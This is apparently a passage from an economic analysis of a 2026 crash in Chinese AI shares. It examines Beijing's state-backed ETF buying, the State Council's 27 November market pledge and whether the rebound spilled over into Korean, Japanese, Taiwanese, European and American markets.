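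Chatham House expected China to survive such a crash because its AI industry drew on state investment, subsidies and private capital, and favoured smaller, cheaper models. The crash came in China instead, and the varied funding helped. DeepSeek could get money from industrial companies, ByteDance from banks and Alibaba from its own reserves. But the models are no longer small: K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and an analyst quoted by Global Times expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. Chinese labs will need far more money to build those than they needed in 2025, so they are probably less protected than Chatham House thought.

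The argument also assumed that models had almost stopped improving, which would have made it hard for American labs to justify their prices. But models improved rapidly in 2026, and customers still had reasons to pay for the best ones.

For the crash to help American AI companies by weakening their Chinese competitors, Chinese labs would have to pull back and American companies would have to win their customers. By late November, the crash had not forced Chinese labs to pull back. Many of their customers chose a Chinese model because it was cheap, and if the labs did pull back, these customers would probably keep using the copy they had or switch to a free American model, such as Google's Gemma. Neither choice would bring OpenAI or Anthropic much revenue.

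Chinese labs also seem to rely on American labs more than American labs rely on them. The American government accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. If that is true, a collapse of the American labs would deprive Chinese labs of training material, an effect that Chatham House left out. American labs would lose no comparable source if Moonshot failed. They would have one less competitor, but export controls, which may delay Tencent's next model, have so far held back Chinese labs more than the stock market has.

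## Did Beijing's support for the market matter abroad?

Beijing's support moved Chinese AI shares a great deal but seems to have moved foreign ones very little. On 27 November 2026, a promise from the Chinese cabinet helped send the STAR50 up more than 15%. AI shares in Seoul, Tokyo and New York also rose that day, but the recovery in Seoul and New York had begun before the announcement, and analysts mostly gave other reasons for the gains.

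Beijing's support for the Chinese market could affect other countries in two ways. If losses in Shanghai spread abroad, limiting them would protect foreign shares. A steadier market would also let Chinese chipmakers keep selling new shares, which helps their foreign equipment suppliers and hurts their foreign competitors. Keeping capital flowing to technology companies was one of Beijing's motives from the start. *Why China’s market rescue matters for a durable bull run* (Zhang, 2026) linked the July rescue to an urgent wish to do this and to protect small investors.

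### How the national team buys shares

Chinese investors call state-backed institutions that buy shares when the market swings sharply the "national team". Yicai Global's *China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures to Stabilize* (2026) names two of them, Central Huijin Investment and China Securities Finance. The state sold shares during the rally but was buying again by 21 July, four days after the STAR50 fell 7%.

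The national team works largely through exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds the shares in an index, and its units trade on an exchange like shares. When someone subscribes for new units, the fund uses the money to buy the shares in the index, or the subscriber buys those shares and hands them over. If AI companies make up 40% of an index, 100 billion yuan put into a fund that follows it buys 40 billion yuan of AI shares. The other 60 billion goes to banks, liquor makers and other companies in the index. The state can support hundreds of companies this way without choosing between them, but much of the money doesn't go to the shares that have fallen furthest.

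From early October to late November, investors put nearly 800 billion yuan (about US$119 billion) more into share ETFs than they took out, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Xinhua credits this money with supporting the main indexes but does not say how much of it came from the state. Insurers, brokers and savers can also buy ETFs, so the state's part could be far below 800 billion yuan, or above it if other investors took out more than they put in. A large part was probably state money, since many private investors were retreating. For example, margin debt fell by about 190 billion yuan between 27 October and 20 November.

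Listed companies and their shareholders also bought nearly 60 billion yuan of the companies' own shares. Xinhua calls this far more than usual, but it is less than a tenth of the ETF sum.

The cut in the minimum margin requirement from 100% to 80% lets an investor with 100,000 yuan borrow 125,000 yuan to buy shares, up from 100,000. It added no state money. The change may bring in buyers, but those who borrow the full amount will get a margin call sooner if prices fall again.

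Beijing's support did not stop the decline. The STAR50 kept falling for three months after the July rescue. The 800 billion yuan that went into ETFs in the autumn roughly equals the drop in margin debt since June, yet ChiNext lost another 9% between the end of October and 26 November. The buying may well have slowed the fall, though nobody can tell how low prices would have gone without it, and it probably helped make Shanghai's losses on 6 November milder than Seoul's.

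### The promise of 27 November

On Friday 27 November, Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting of China's cabinet, the State Council, on the capital market. The cabinet called for state-backed funds to do more to steady share prices, and for Central Huijin to act more like a stabilisation fund and provide "sufficient liquidity", according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026). It also called for companies to pay higher dividends and buy back more shares, and for insurers and pension funds to invest more. Reports of the meeting gave no sum or timetable.

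The wording impressed investors anyway. According to Liu (2026), in *China's State Council meeting calls for greater role by 'national team'*, the meeting was the second in a month at which the State Council had issued instructions on the capital market, and its published summary was the first to use the term "national team".

The government usually publishes these summaries after the market closes, but it released this one around noon, during the exchanges' lunch break. Tian Lihui of Nankai University told Yicai Global that the government chose the hour to influence expectations while people were still trading. Because of the break, we can also separate the gains before the news from the gains after it. The midday figures below come from 每日经济新闻's *创业板指半日涨3.79%，科创50指数大涨4.43%，芯片产业链集体走强* (2026), and the last column is calculated from the other two.

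| Index | Midday, before the news | Close | Gain after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Composite | +0.28% | +3.73% | about 3.4% |
| ChiNext | +3.79% | +11.61% | about 7.5% |
| STAR50 | +4.43% | more than +15% | more than 10% |

The STAR Composite closed 14.21% higher. The CSI 300 rose 4.17%, its biggest gain in a day since October 2024.

About a third of ChiNext's gain came before the announcement. Word of the meeting may have leaked, or Chinese chip shares may have been recovering along with Korean ones. But after the announcement the whole market rose, with chip shares leading and banks lagging, even though state purchases of broad index funds would include both. Investors apparently took the promise as a reason to return to the shares that had lost the most.

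### AI shares elsewhere on the same day

If Beijing's promise to buy Chinese shares raised the share prices of Samsung or Microsoft, that would be spillover from a gain rather than a loss, because the promise does not change how many memory chips Samsung sells or what Microsoft pays to borrow. This is an imperfect test of whether the crash spilled over, since frightened investors may react more strongly to bad news from abroad than to good news. Still, if Shanghai's losses had seriously hurt foreign markets, a 10% jump there in one afternoon should have raised foreign share prices at least a little.

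| Market | Change on 27 November | Trading time left after noon in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Kospi (South Korea) | +4.34% | 2½ hours |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | +2.11% | 2½ hours |
| Taiwan's main index | +0.40% | 1½ hours |
| Main British, French and German indexes | +0.6% to +0.9% | the whole day |
| Nasdaq Composite (United States) | +2.31% | the whole session, shortened |
| Philadelphia chip index (United States) | +4.69% | the whole session, shortened |

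The Korean gain, which looks like the best candidate for spillover, began before the State Council's announcement. The Kospi turned firmly upwards at about 10 a.m. in Seoul, which is an hour ahead of Beijing, according to 성 (2026), in *외인 '사자' 반도체株 '불기둥'⋯코스피 4% 급등 '4910선'*. At 10:22 the Kosdaq, an index of mostly smaller companies, was rising so fast that the exchange briefly halted computerised buying. It was then 9:22 in Beijing, before the Shanghai market opened and more than two and a half hours before the announcement.

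The Kospi's gain widened considerably in the afternoon, so the Chinese news may have added to it. But an analyst at Daishin Securities credited rising American share futures (contracts that trade even when New York is closed), purchases by foreigners and hopes for South Korea's own stabilisation fund. The "policy support" in the title of Yonhap's *Seoul shares rally over 4% on hopes of policy support* (2026) was also Korean. The authorities in Seoul had announced measures the week before and were about to discuss enlarging their 10 trillion won (US$7.5 billion) fund.

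Korean shares also had large losses to recover. The Kospi fell 6.16% on 25 November, when investment banks lowered their price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix and investors worried about new American tariffs (Park, 2026, *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh*). Friday's gain did not make up for that day's loss.

In Tokyo, Advantest, which makes machines for testing chips, rose 7%. 오 (2026), in *[일본 증시] 닛케이 2.11% 급등...어드밴테스트 7%·이비덴 9% 상승*, credited American futures and the rise in Seoul, so any Chinese influence on Korea could have reached Japan indirectly. But Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end higher on dip-buying* (2026) attributed Tokyo's gains to bargain hunting and reinvested dividends. As a Chinese state agency, Xinhua had good reason to mention Beijing's support if Tokyo analysts were talking about it.

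Taiwan's market provides little evidence of whether Beijing's support mattered abroad, because it closed half an hour after Shanghai's afternoon session began and Taiwan's government was also propping up prices. State-run banks bought more than NT$29.3 billion of shares that day, while foreigners sold TSMC shares for the twelfth session in a row, according to 三立新聞網's *【盤前】土洋對作！國家隊293億加碼「護國神山」* (2026).

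European investors had the whole day to react, but the main German and French indexes rose by less than 1%. They had gained 2.1% and 1.6% on Thursday, before any news from Beijing.

American shares rose more, but their recovery had begun four days earlier. The Nasdaq Composite gained 6.68% over the week and was already up about 4.3% by Wednesday's close. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) describes investors looking for bargains after a steep fall and does not mention China. Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group thought a bounce was "inevitable" because investors had sold so much. Trading was thin in New York's half-day session after Thanksgiving, so fairly small orders could move prices a long way.

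*美股半日市 納指升逾2%*, from the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, comes closest to crediting China. It says American shares followed gains in markets abroad and renewed enthusiasm for AI, but it does not single out Shanghai. Other news may have held the gains back. APA's *US-Börsen erholen sich weiter an verkürztem Handelstag* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a data centre in Shanghai was using Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 2.5% before ending the day 0.8% higher. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December.

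These figures don't rule out a modest effect. Judging by the Ningbo University study, a 10% jump in Chinese electronics shares would coincide with a rise of roughly 1% to 3% in American chip shares, including any rise caused by news that affected both. An effect that small would be hard to notice on a day when American chip shares rose 4.69% for several other reasons.

Chinese experts told Liu that the rebound would make investors across Asia and the rest of the world more willing to take risks, and might draw foreign capital back into Chinese assets. These effects would partly offset each other abroad, because some of the money moving to China would come from other markets. Korea showed no sign of losing money to China. Foreigners bought a net 1.13 trillion won of Korean shares on 27 November and were still buying on 3 December.

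### December

The Chinese rally continued on Monday 30 November. Investors had traded 1.49 trillion yuan of shares by midday (王 and 袁, 2026, *半日成交1.49万亿 创业板指涨2.77%*), more than on the whole of 26 November. Prices then slipped. By 4 December the STAR50 had kept about three quarters of its gains from the two big sessions, and ChiNext slightly less than half. The CSI 300 closed on 3 December almost exactly where it had on the day of the State Council meeting. The promise had raised the market for at least a week, but had not started a lasting climb.

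South Korea's Kospi reached 5,518.27 on 3 December, 12% above its close on 27 November, while the STAR50 rose less than 3% over the same period. On 1 December, the STAR50 fell 3.54% and the Kospi rose 1.21%. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*, attributed the Kospi's rise to record Korean exports, which had doubled in a year thanks to chips, and to hopes that the Korean stabilisation fund would step in. On 3 December, shares in power equipment makers rose sharply in Seoul after the US House of Representatives passed an economic bill, according to Lee (2026), in *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500*.

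Taiwan's index moved more like the Chinese ones. It jumped 4.6% on 30 November, in the first session after local elections, and 三立新聞網's *【收盤】開高走高漲1811點 第四大漲點！櫃買70家漲停 台積電大漲百元* (2026) attributed the rise to gains on Wall Street and the rebound in AI shares. It fell 2.6% on 4 December, when ChiNext lost 4.48%. Two days are too few to tell whether China's market influenced Taiwan's or both responded to a shared influence.

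### "Imported risks"

The Chinese government describes the danger as coming from abroad. At its meeting, the State Council called for a stronger ability to guard against "imported risks". Xinhua said that swings in overseas technology shares since early October had made a "sustained impact on Chinese stocks". An economist at Industrial Securities, a Chinese broker, told Xinhua that China needed better warning systems and should use its stabilisation funds to keep short-lived foreign shocks from causing sharp swings at home.

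This account is at least partly right for October and November. Chinese chip shares fell on 29 October after bad news from Samsung and Alphabet, and again on 6 November after Wall Street's crash. Some of what officials call imported risk, such as higher bond yields, was a shock shared with other markets, but it did come from outside China.

Beijing's support for the market cannot explain why the Nasdaq 100 rose through August and September toward its October record while Chinese shares kept falling. By mid-October, the STAR50 had already suffered about four fifths of the loss it would show by the end of the month.

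July is harder to judge. Beijing was trying to rescue the market by 21 July, but AI shares were also falling in Seoul and New York, so the decline in China could have had a foreign or a domestic cause. China Daily's *Policy boost lifts hopes of A-share market rebound* (2026) reported at the time that analysts considered China's long-term economic and technological path intact and hoped for stronger state support.

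Officials also have a reason to blame Wall Street, since doing so draws attention away from the margin debt that built up under Chinese regulators and from the prices small investors paid in June.
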